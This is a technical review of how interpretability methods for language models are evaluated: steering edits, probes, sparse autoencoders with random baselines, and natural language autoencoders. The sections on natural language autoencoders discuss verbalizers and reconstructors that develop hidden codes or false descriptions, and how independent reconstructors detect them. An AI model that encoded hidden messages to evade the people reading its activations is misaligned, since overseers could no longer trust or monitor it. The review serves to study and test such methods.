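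The lens edits were also nearly at right angles to the SAE edits, which shows that the two methods make different changes. This fits the idea that the lenses act directly on the output while SAE features act through the later layers, but doesn't establish it, because unrelated vectors in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

This matters mainly if we take a lens edit's success as evidence that the model represents coffee along that direction in the middle layers. If we only want the model to say "coffee", an edit that works is useful however it works.

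### A steering vector that only changed the answer

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes an edit that looks like a change in reasoning but behaves like a bias towards one word. Yuan and Vlachos asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model was almost always right when the statement did follow, as with "Bob is a friend of Alice" after "Alice is a friend of Bob". But it never answered "contradiction", even for "Alice is married to Alice" after "Alice is married to Bob".

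One study calculated a steering vector from the average difference between activations on questions the model got right and those it got wrong, and added it at layer 13 of 16. When the vector was applied only to contradictions, the model got all of them right. When it was applied to 500 questions of the kind the model could already answer, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times.

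The vector had captured the wrong difference. The model got the questions right when the answer was "entailment" and wrong when it was "contradiction", so the vector could separate the two answers without containing anything about the logic.

Yuan and Vlachos compared adding the vector with adding a constant to the answer's logit, which leaves the activations unchanged. The two edits gave exactly the same accuracy on the original task and on three other reasoning tests. By itself, that is not very strong evidence, because they tuned the constant to match the vector's effect, and two edits that force the same answer must have the same accuracy. They got stronger evidence by varying when they added the vector. Adding it only when the model wrote its answer had the full effect, but adding it only during the written reasoning before the answer had none.

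The paper is inconsistent about weaker edits. It says that no strength repairs contradictions without damaging the questions the model could already answer, but it also reports 100% accuracy on the original task for strengths between 0.25 and 1, without restricting the edit to contradictions. The diagnosis is therefore secure only for the strength of 1.5 used in the main tests.

Their checks also apply to subject–verb agreement and to the topic benchmark:

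- Compare the edit with a plain logit bias. If adding a constant to the logit of "are" does just as well, the edit is no evidence about how the model represents the subject.
- Try the edit where the model is already right and should stay right. An edit meant to improve the model's handling of long sentences should not make it write "are" after a short singular subject.
- Measure how closely the edit lines up with the answer words' vectors in the unembedding matrix. A close match late in the model suggests a direct effect on the output.

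Researchers can also count words that the method did not use to construct the edit. If an edit really makes the subject plural, it should also change "has" to "have" and "walks" to "walk". For coffee, researchers could count related words such as "espresso". This reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, because related words often have similar vectors in the unembedding matrix, so raising the logit of "coffee" may also raise that of "espresso" a little. To allow for this, researchers can calculate u·e for every word, add these amounts to the logits of the unedited model, and check whether the real edit has any further effect.

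### What prompting adds as a baseline

Prompting shows how well a model can do what the edit is meant to make it do. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each response expressed a concept on a scale from 0 to 2. A single word is less likely to satisfy this rating than it is to satisfy a word count. They also measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities.

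On both models, no method that edits activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. Some of their results for Gemma-2-2B-it on English prompts show the trade-off:

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance to the prompt | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR, a learned edit whose strength varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
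| Average difference between activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

With A-PSR, responses expressed the concepts more strongly than with prompting, but they lost over four times as much relevance. The average difference did worse than prompting in all three respects. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the same English prompts, and they acknowledge that this may make these scores slightly optimistic.

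They found that methods that needed no further training, including the SAE-based ones, generally had worse trade-offs than those that learned their edits. The SAE-based methods did not do well even though the concepts came from a list of SAE features, which might have been expected to favour them, much as Bhalla and colleagues' choice of concepts may have favoured the logit lens.

An edit can do worse than prompting even if the interpretation behind it is correct, because a prompt can influence every layer and token position in ways the model learned throughout training, while an edit usually changes one layer. The edit's side effects are more informative than this comparison. If the model writes about the right topic but loses track of the question, the edit has probably changed more than the topic.

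### When the output cannot be the judge

Some methods use the model's output to construct the edit. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called HDMI, which needs no editing probe. To change "is" to "are", HDMI moves the activation in the direction that most increases the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". At the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' vectors in the unembedding matrix.

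Khorasani and colleagues therefore can't judge this edit by the verb, so they use only validation probes, which they train on separate, resampled data, as Canby and colleagues did. They test the edit and several older methods on the same collection of Wikipedia sentences.

| Method | Model | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
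| AlterRep | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| HDMI | Pythia-70m | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | Pythia-70m | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

AlterRep has high completeness in both models, as it does in BERT, but its selectivity is much lower in Pythia-70m. HDMI has the highest reliability in both models.

HDMI's completeness is harder to interpret. A model that is good at agreement chooses a plural verb almost exactly when the subject is plural, so at the last layer, a probe trained to detect the subject's number may be detecting the verb that the model is about to produce. Resampling can't separate the subject's number from the verb unless the data include enough sentences where the model makes mistakes, and BERT chose the right verb in 98.6% of Canby and colleagues' test sentences. An edit that only pushes the model towards "are" could therefore make the validation probe classify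 the subject as plural. Editing an earlier layer at the subject's position, before the model has combined the subject with the rest of the sentence, would be a better test.

Selectivity can be uninformative too. On a second dataset, all four methods that Khorasani and colleagues compared had a selectivity of exactly 1 in both models for agreement across one type of relative clause. The edits were supposed to preserve the kind of preposition that came shortly before the verb. In sentences built from a template without prepositions, that property would never vary, so a probe could learn to give the same answer every time and any edit would appear perfectly selective. Researchers should check that the property to be preserved varies in their data and that the probe can detect it.

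### Using both readouts

The model's output can show that an edit has no effect on behaviour, but not whether a successful edit worked through the intended property. Canby and colleagues fed edited BERT activations back into the model and measured how often it still chose the right verb. In general, more reliable edits changed the verb more often, and AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong form almost every time. The nonlinear edits, however, had their largest effect on the verb at strengths above the most reliable ones, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity had dropped sharply. Someone who looked only at the verb would have picked a strength that also damaged the information about the other noun.

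Validation probes can detect this kind of damage if researchers have labelled the property that changed, but the probes can't show whether the model uses that property. When researchers also measure the model's behaviour, disagreements between the probes and the behaviour are often the most useful result.

| Validation probe | Model's output | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The model uses the property, or the edit also changed something else that affects the output |
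| Changes | Stays the same | The model does not use the property here, or the probe reads a correlated property |
| Stays the same | Changes | The edit works through another property, or the probe misjudges edited activations |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The edit was too weak or in the wrong place |

In the first case, selectivity and the comparison with a plain logit bias help researchers choose between the explanations. In the second, they can retrain the probe on resampled data. If its reading still changes, it becomes more likely that the model carries the property at that point without using it. The last case gives no evidence about whether the model uses the property, because the edit never changed it.

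A single readout is enough for some claims. If researchers claim only that an edit removes grammatical number from an activation, they should test this with validation probes, ideally of more than one type. If they claim only that an edit makes a model write about coffee, they can rely on the output and a measure of coherence. A claim that the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb requires both probes and the model's output, because it concerns both what the edit changed and what the model then did.

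## Random baselines and models with known answers

Even a careful test will sometimes pass a false claim, and researchers can measure how often. They can run the same pipeline on a null baseline, something with nothing real to find, such as random directions or an untrained model. If the pipeline reports success there too, its success on the real model is weak evidence for the claim. They can also build data or a model from features they chose themselves, and check whether the pipeline finds those features and no others. In the Bayes ratio from earlier, the null baseline estimates P(success if the claim is false), while the known features can be used to estimate both that probability and P(success if the claim is true).

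### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for testing many voxels at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this with interpretability methods that find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It proposes treating each finding as a statistical estimate. Researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained model and for B randomised versions. Then

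p = (1 + number of randomised models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised models, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. With 20 it is just under 0.05, and with three it is 0.25.

The paper applies this test to linear probes that read from BERT whether a film review is positive. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. Much of this information is already in the word embeddings, and random layers preserve it, so a probe can beat guessing by using structure that was in the network's input. A probe for grammatical number at the noun has the same problem, since "key" and "keys" are already different words in the input.

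A claim about geography held up better. Probes on Pythia-160m's embeddings of place names already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Adding random layers on top of the trained embeddings reduced this to about 38%, and probes on the model's own final layers explained clearly more than probes on the random ones.

An older control for probes randomises the labels instead of the model. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them, so if it does almost as well on them as on real parts of speech, its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about the model. The equivalent for an intervention is to fit the edit to scrambled labels and measure its effect, as Eftekharizadeh did in the study of the expert's cue.

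### Three thousand planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used both planted answers and null baselines to test SAEs. For the planted answers, they made artificial activations of 100 numbers each:

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

Here f₁ to f₃₂₀₀ are random directions, bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is that feature's strength. On average, 20 features were active at once. Each SAE had room for 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, the same numbers as in the data.

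They compared TopK SAEs, described earlier, with three other designs. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of features across a batch rather than for each activation. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka trains the first few features to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and does the same for successively larger sets.

| SAE design | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when frequencies vary widely |
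|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With varied frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67%.

A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct activations without finding the planted features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so it accounts for 0.35² ≈ 12% of the activation's squared length. Subtracting that part, finding the best match for the remainder and repeating until 20 matches have been removed leaves about 0.88²⁰ ≈ 8%. A random dictionary could therefore explain around 90% of the variance if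 directions were chosen from it well enough. SAE encoders choose less well than this, but an explained variance of 71% is still weak evidence that the SAE has found the planted features.

This test is also unusually hard because so many directions share so few dimensions. By the same kind of estimate, each planted feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with its closest neighbour. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, which makes that similarity about 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need a billion features to be that crowded. An SAE could therefore fail on the 100-number activations and still do well on a real model, although TopK's success shows that the equally common features were at least recoverable.

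SynthSAEBench is also more realistic in that some features can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and others tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each SAE feature on how well it detects the planted feature it matches best, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best SAE design scored about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with the right labels scored 0.97. A design called Matching Pursuit, which repeatedly subtracts the best match as in the calculation above, had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the space more crowded, it recovered features even less well, although its reconstruction improved.

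Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka recovered features better than the four other designs they tried. But when Korznikov and colleagues tested their own set of four designs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last, with an average similarity to the planted features of 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK, at 20 active features. The two studies used different training settings and measures of similarity, and the first did not include TopK. Even when the correct features are known, a ranking of methods can depend on how researchers train and score them.

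### SAEs with random parts

For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the directions that the SAE adds together are random and never change. Training only decides when to use each one.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature are random and never change. Training sets the activation threshold and the direction that the feature adds.
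- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions start out random and can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They trained all of these on 500 million tokens. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active features, averaged over three training runs:

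| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the feature whose activation differs most between, say, positive and negative reviews. Random guessing would score 0.5. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

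The study also measured interpretability by having GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from the texts that activated it most. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the feature. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's summary). With the Frozen Encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

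According to the paper's summary, the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The interpretability and editing scores come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing, and the probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing. Taking the best of three baselines for each measure favours the baselines, just as reporting the best of many features favours that feature.

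"Match" is also too strong for the results as a whole. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three runs of each SAE, some of the other comparisons may have missed real differences.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is a questionable null because its directions can still change a lot during training. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature is practically certain not to reach a similarity of 0.8 with any starting point. The directions therefore can't match the true features closely, but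 a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a successful edit.

With a stricter limit of 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, still well above the Frozen Decoder's 0.55. Even that limit allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature at right angles to the starting point, so the high editing scores may depend on the small movements that such limits allow.

### How RAVEL scores an edit

The editing scores come from RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built to test whether a method can change one fact about something without changing others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, researchers might take the feature that is supposed to hold a city's country and copy its value from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is

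RAVEL score = (cause + isolation) / 2

where cause is how often the targeted attribute takes the new value, and isolation is how often the other attributes stay the same. Huang and colleagues divide the data so that the test uses either new entities or new prompts, and generally keep only questions that the model answers correctly without an edit.

With this formula, an edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, so it scores 0.5 overall. In the sanity checks on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the partly random ones between 0.48 and 0.52. The trained SAEs barely did better than an edit that does nothing, so it isn't surprising that the partly random ones did about as well.

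Layer 12 is more informative. The fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above the do-nothing edit there, the Frozen Encoder 0.14 and the Frozen Decoder 0.05. The Frozen Decoder achieved only about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement over doing nothing, even though its raw score was about three quarters as high (0.55 against 0.72). The Frozen Encoder is the stronger evidence against the metric, because it achieved nearly two thirds of that improvement with random activation patterns.

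Part of the explanation may be how researchers choose the features to edit. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for SAEs that includes RAVEL, trains a mask to select which feature values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". If training rewards masks for successful edits, as it does in Huang and colleagues' experiments with masks, this is an output-trained design. Training can then produce a working edit from thousands of features even if none of them represents "country".

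Huang and colleagues originally picked SAE features with a classifier that predicted the attribute, which is closer to an independently fitted design. With this method, an SAE for Llama2-7B scored 0.49 on new entities, slightly worse than doing nothing. The model and SAE also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference in scores to the mask. Training the same kind of mask on ordinary neurons would be a useful check. In Llama2-7B, a mask of this kind scored 0.54 when its training rewarded both cause and isolation.

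### Testing the metrics themselves

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested some of the metrics directly, using an "oracle" whose features are exactly the planted ones and 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. A good metric should give the oracle the top score.

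The Spurious Correlation Removal metric starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading pattern, such as treating "doctor" and "male" as the same thing. Researchers remove the SAE features most associated with "male" and measure how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting of 10 removed features, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed features, the rank correlation between this score and true feature recovery was −0.64, so SAEs that recovered more of the true features tended to score worse. Another metric, Targeted Probe Perturbation, was roughly uncorrelated with feature recovery at its standard setting.

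Probing with a few features did much better. Its correlation with recovery was between 0.49 and 0.76 for planted features that the SAEs should have learned, depending on the number of features in the probe, and between 0.01 and 0.23 for single features too rare for the SAEs to learn. This supports using probing to compare trained SAEs, but a metric can rank them in roughly the right order and still give a partly random SAE a high score. Probing also stops being informative for good SAEs. With 16 features per probe, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the planted features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

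Noise may explain some of the close results in the sanity checks. Chanin estimates that, on a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B, two single runs of one-feature probing must differ by about 0.035 before we can be confident that the difference is real. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although averaging over three runs reduces the noise. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of five and needs a difference of only 0.004. Repeating the comparison with that version would show whether trained SAEs have a small but reliable advantage.

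RAVEL and the interpretability score need real language, so Chanin could not test them with artificial activations. An alternative is to test SAEs on a task that researchers already understand well. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used GPT-2 small's ability to work out who receives something in a sentence. They built a feature for "the recipient is John" by averaging the activations for all sentences where this is true and subtracting the overall average. Such features show roughly how well an SAE could do if it found the right concepts. Features from some newer SAE designs, trained on text from this task, worked about as well as these supervised features for editing the names.

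This is one of the better results for SAEs, but the researchers had to know the relevant concepts beforehand. A random baseline would make the result easier to interpret, because coming close to the supervised features is impressive only if random features fall well short of them.

### Choosing a null

The right null depends on the claim, because each one removes something different.

| What researchers randomise | What it means if the null scores just as high |
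|---|---|
| The labels | The probe or edit can fit almost any labels |
| The direction of the edit | Many edits of this size have the same effect |
| Part of the SAE | The score does not depend on what that part learned |
| The layers after the embeddings | The information may come from the words alone |
| All the model's weights | The score does not depend on anything the model learned |

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of models with all their weights randomised. They found that the features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. This casts doubt on the interpretability score as evidence of what a model has learned, but a feature from a trained model may still be real. Earlier results from alignment maps on untrained networks raised a similar concern about DAS.

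Whatever they randomise, researchers should keep everything else the same, or the null may fail for an irrelevant reason and make the method look better than it is. Four things matter most:

- **Length.** A long vector usually changes the output more than a short one, so a random direction needs the same length as the direction under test. Eftekharizadeh's controls were sometimes much shorter than the edit.
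- **Spread.** Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a direction chosen uniformly at random mostly points where little happens. Korznikov and colleagues also drew random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. This raised the variance explained by the Frozen Decoder from 0.43 to 0.57.
- **Sparsity.** An SAE with more active features has more material for reconstructing or editing an activation, so both SAEs should have the same number active.
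- **Search effort.** If researchers searched 1,000 features, they should compare the winner with the best of 1,000 random directions, not with a single random direction.

A null can also be too strong. If it keeps the property the claim is about, a real finding will fail to beat it. The Soft-Frozen Decoder may be an example, and so may a partly trained model that has already learned the behaviour. It helps to use several nulls and report each score separately.

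Some nulls take a lot of computation. Each SAE in the sanity checks took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so 20 random versions would take ten days. Shuffling labels or randomly rotating the activations takes far less. For some measures, researchers can use a random dictionary, which requires no training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses this kind of null to compare SAEs from different training runs. In experiments with limited computing power, the SAEs' directions were barely more similar to each other than random directions would be, within 1.5% of the null, even though reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

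Several different explanations of the same behavior can beat a random baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which two parts of a network, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Circuits with only A, only B, or both all reproduce the output perfectly, so all three would beat a random circuit. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one part at a time. If they set A to 0 when the input is 1, the real output stays at 1 because B is still 1, but the circuit with only A predicts 0.

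Researchers can check whether a method handles such cases by planting the circuit themselves. Liu and Chen's extra pathways were one example. InterpBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention as a counterpart to their own benchmark, provides partly synthetic transformers for testing circuit discovery. Researchers have also trained a language model to be misaligned so that auditors could look for the problem. Planted answers are most useful when the people developing a method don't know them. Otherwise, they may adjust the method until it finds those answers, which makes the benchmark part of the data used to fit the method.

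## Explanations in words and the decoders trained alongside them

One SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and a second score them. Each label's wording is part of the interpretation, and it needs a test that does not depend on how the first model produced it.

### Labels for SAE features

As in the sanity checks on SAEs, the labelling model works from the excerpts that activate a feature most, and the scoring model uses the label to predict the feature's activations. There are several versions of this score, and van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four:

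- Simulation: the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- Detection: the scorer says which excerpts activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked, and says whether the marked tokens fit the label.
- Purity: the scorer rates how well excerpts match the label, and researchers check whether the strongest activations fall on the best matches.

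Scoring a label on the excerpts its author read is double dipping. Suppose the top excerpts for a feature that responds to plural nouns all come from recipes. The label "ingredients" then fits them as well as "plural nouns" does, and only new excerpts can show that "ingredients" is wrong.

New excerpts don't expose a label that is too broad. For example, the Pythia-70m feature that responds mainly to plural words for people could be labeled "plural nouns". If a scorer using this label sees 50 words that activate the feature and 50 random words, 5 of which are plural nouns of other kinds, it accepts 55 words and gets 95 of the 100 right. If the random words are replaced with plural nouns like "balloons" and "lamps", it accepts all 100 and gets only 50 right. Researchers therefore need contrasting examples, which fit the label but do not activate the feature. They should also include weak activations,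 because a feature can respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another.

Better examples do not help if the labelling and scoring models make the same mistakes. When one model does both jobs, a vague label may score well because the model interprets it the same way each time, even though a person would read it differently. Using a different model for scoring and checking some labels by hand reduce this risk.

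None of these scores measures how a feature affects the model's output. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the researchers who first automated the procedure, for neurons in GPT-2, also warned that a label can score well whether it captures what a neuron does or something correlated with it.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may be hard to interpret, the label may be bad, or the scorer may have misread a good label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adapts the existing methods to work without a written label, which removes the last two possibilities, and compares the results with human ratings.

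### How much the pipeline affects the score

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how far scores depend on arbitrary choices. They scored about 250 features at a time from SAEs for two models, and changed one part of the pipeline while keeping the rest fixed. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

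It is close to 1 if each feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes, and close to 0 if the differences between features are mostly noise. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
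| Labelling model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a label hardly changes its score, except with fuzzing, but drawing different examples from the same corpus can change it a great deal. On Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. With simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that when two papers report different scores for two SAE designs, the difference may come from the papers' pipelines.

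Some of the variation in scores across text sources reflects real differences, since a feature can have a clear meaning in code and none in encyclopedia articles. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text, where such differences are a less convincing explanation.

The results are worse for individual features than for averages. Noise from the draw should largely cancel out over 250 features, and the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different sources of text. Comparing two SAEs' average scores within one pipeline may therefore still be informative. But someone who picks the ten features with the best labels for a later experiment is selecting mostly on luck, and should first score them again on several fresh draws.

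### A description of a single activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a single activation in ordinary English, whereas a label describes one feature across many texts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V receives an activation h in the place where a word would normally enter its prompt, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R reads only this description and outputs a vector. Training makes the squared distance L between that vector and the original activation small:

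L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Training was unstable when both parts started as plain copies of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read the text before each activation and guess what a language model would be thinking about at that point. They first trained both parts on these guesses, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. During joint training, the verbalizer received a reward when the reconstructor closely reproduced the original activation, and a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing near its initial style.

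In the earlier notation, the verbalizer is the extraction map f and the reconstructor is g. Training rewards them for undoing each other, as it does an SAE's encoder and decoder. Here, though, people can read the text in between, so they may mistake a good reconstruction for proof that the text is true. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, says the method "does speak for itself". The technical paper more cautiously recommends reading descriptions for their themes instead of relying on single claims.

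### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Suppose the verbalizer exchanges the words "singular" and "plural" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor exchanges them back before it reads. Every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but every statement about number is now false. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general case. If σ is any reversible rewriting of the descriptions, then

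(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. A score that depends only on the round trip from activation to activation therefore can't detect σ. This does not show that real NLAs drift into such a code, and the initial training on Claude's guesses works against it. It does rule out taking any value of FVE, however high, as a guarantee.

Šekrst and Geld point to a problem that arises even without a code. A description only has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it. For example, in the description "a plural subject has just ended, and the model is using its number to choose the verb", the first half may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, the second half, which is the part a researcher wants to know, could be replaced by something false with little or no effect on the reconstruction.

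The reverse can also happen, because some true information earns no reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that when both vectors have length 1, the smallest possible average error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the mean of all the activations that lead to this description. Suppose four activations are equally likely, pointing up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them. But left and right average to zero, just as all four do, so the error is 2 with or without the description. Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, in which the reconstructor uses the description to remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation. In three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

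Denamganaï cites an experiment showing that reconstruction can depend little on whether the explanations are true. Researchers trained one NLA from ordinary guesses and another from deliberately implausible ones. The two reached FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's.

### Looking for hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions for hidden codes by rewriting the text before the reconstructor read it. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing or translating into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but these rewrites also remove information.

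This is good evidence against codes that rely on word order or odd phrasing, but weaker evidence against the swap of "singular" and "plural", because a faithful paraphrase or translation could preserve the swap.

A reconstructor that was never trained with the verbalizer is a better detector because it could not have learned a private convention with it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested such a reconstructor on small NLAs for artificial stories and market listings whose facts were all known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and its original reconstructor developed codes, false statements that the reconstruction depended on. For the facts expressed in code, changing the statement affected the reconstruction in 53–89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8–23% with an independent one. True statements kept their effect with the independent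 reconstructor, so it was not simply worse at reading.

The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models seem less affected. Denamganaï used reconstructors to match descriptions to short accounts of a conversation. A reconstructor from a Gemma NLA matched descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations no worse than Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's own reconstructor did have an advantage on Gemma's descriptions in some tests.

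### How many of the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the claims that could be checked against the original text. The Claude NLAs produced false claims at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat through training. Claims were more often right when they concerned a text's theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several token positions rather than appearing once.

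Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of claims from the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. When they retrained such NLAs on three models, this share rose as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and judges, which may explain why Lek and colleagues found a rising rate and the other team a flat one. "Unsupported" claims could also include correct statements about what the model predicts will come next, because the source text does not contain that information.

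The descriptions were still informative. A separate language model that saw only the description picked the real continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the text gives a singer's stage name and then his real name. The description correctly conveys that someone's real name is being revealed, but gives several invented names.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could check single claims by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one, though both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that claims matter more the closer they are to the text's topic, and that true claims matter most because they are usually closest. All the claims were about the input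 text, so the experiment does not show how well deletion would work for claims about the model's reasoning.

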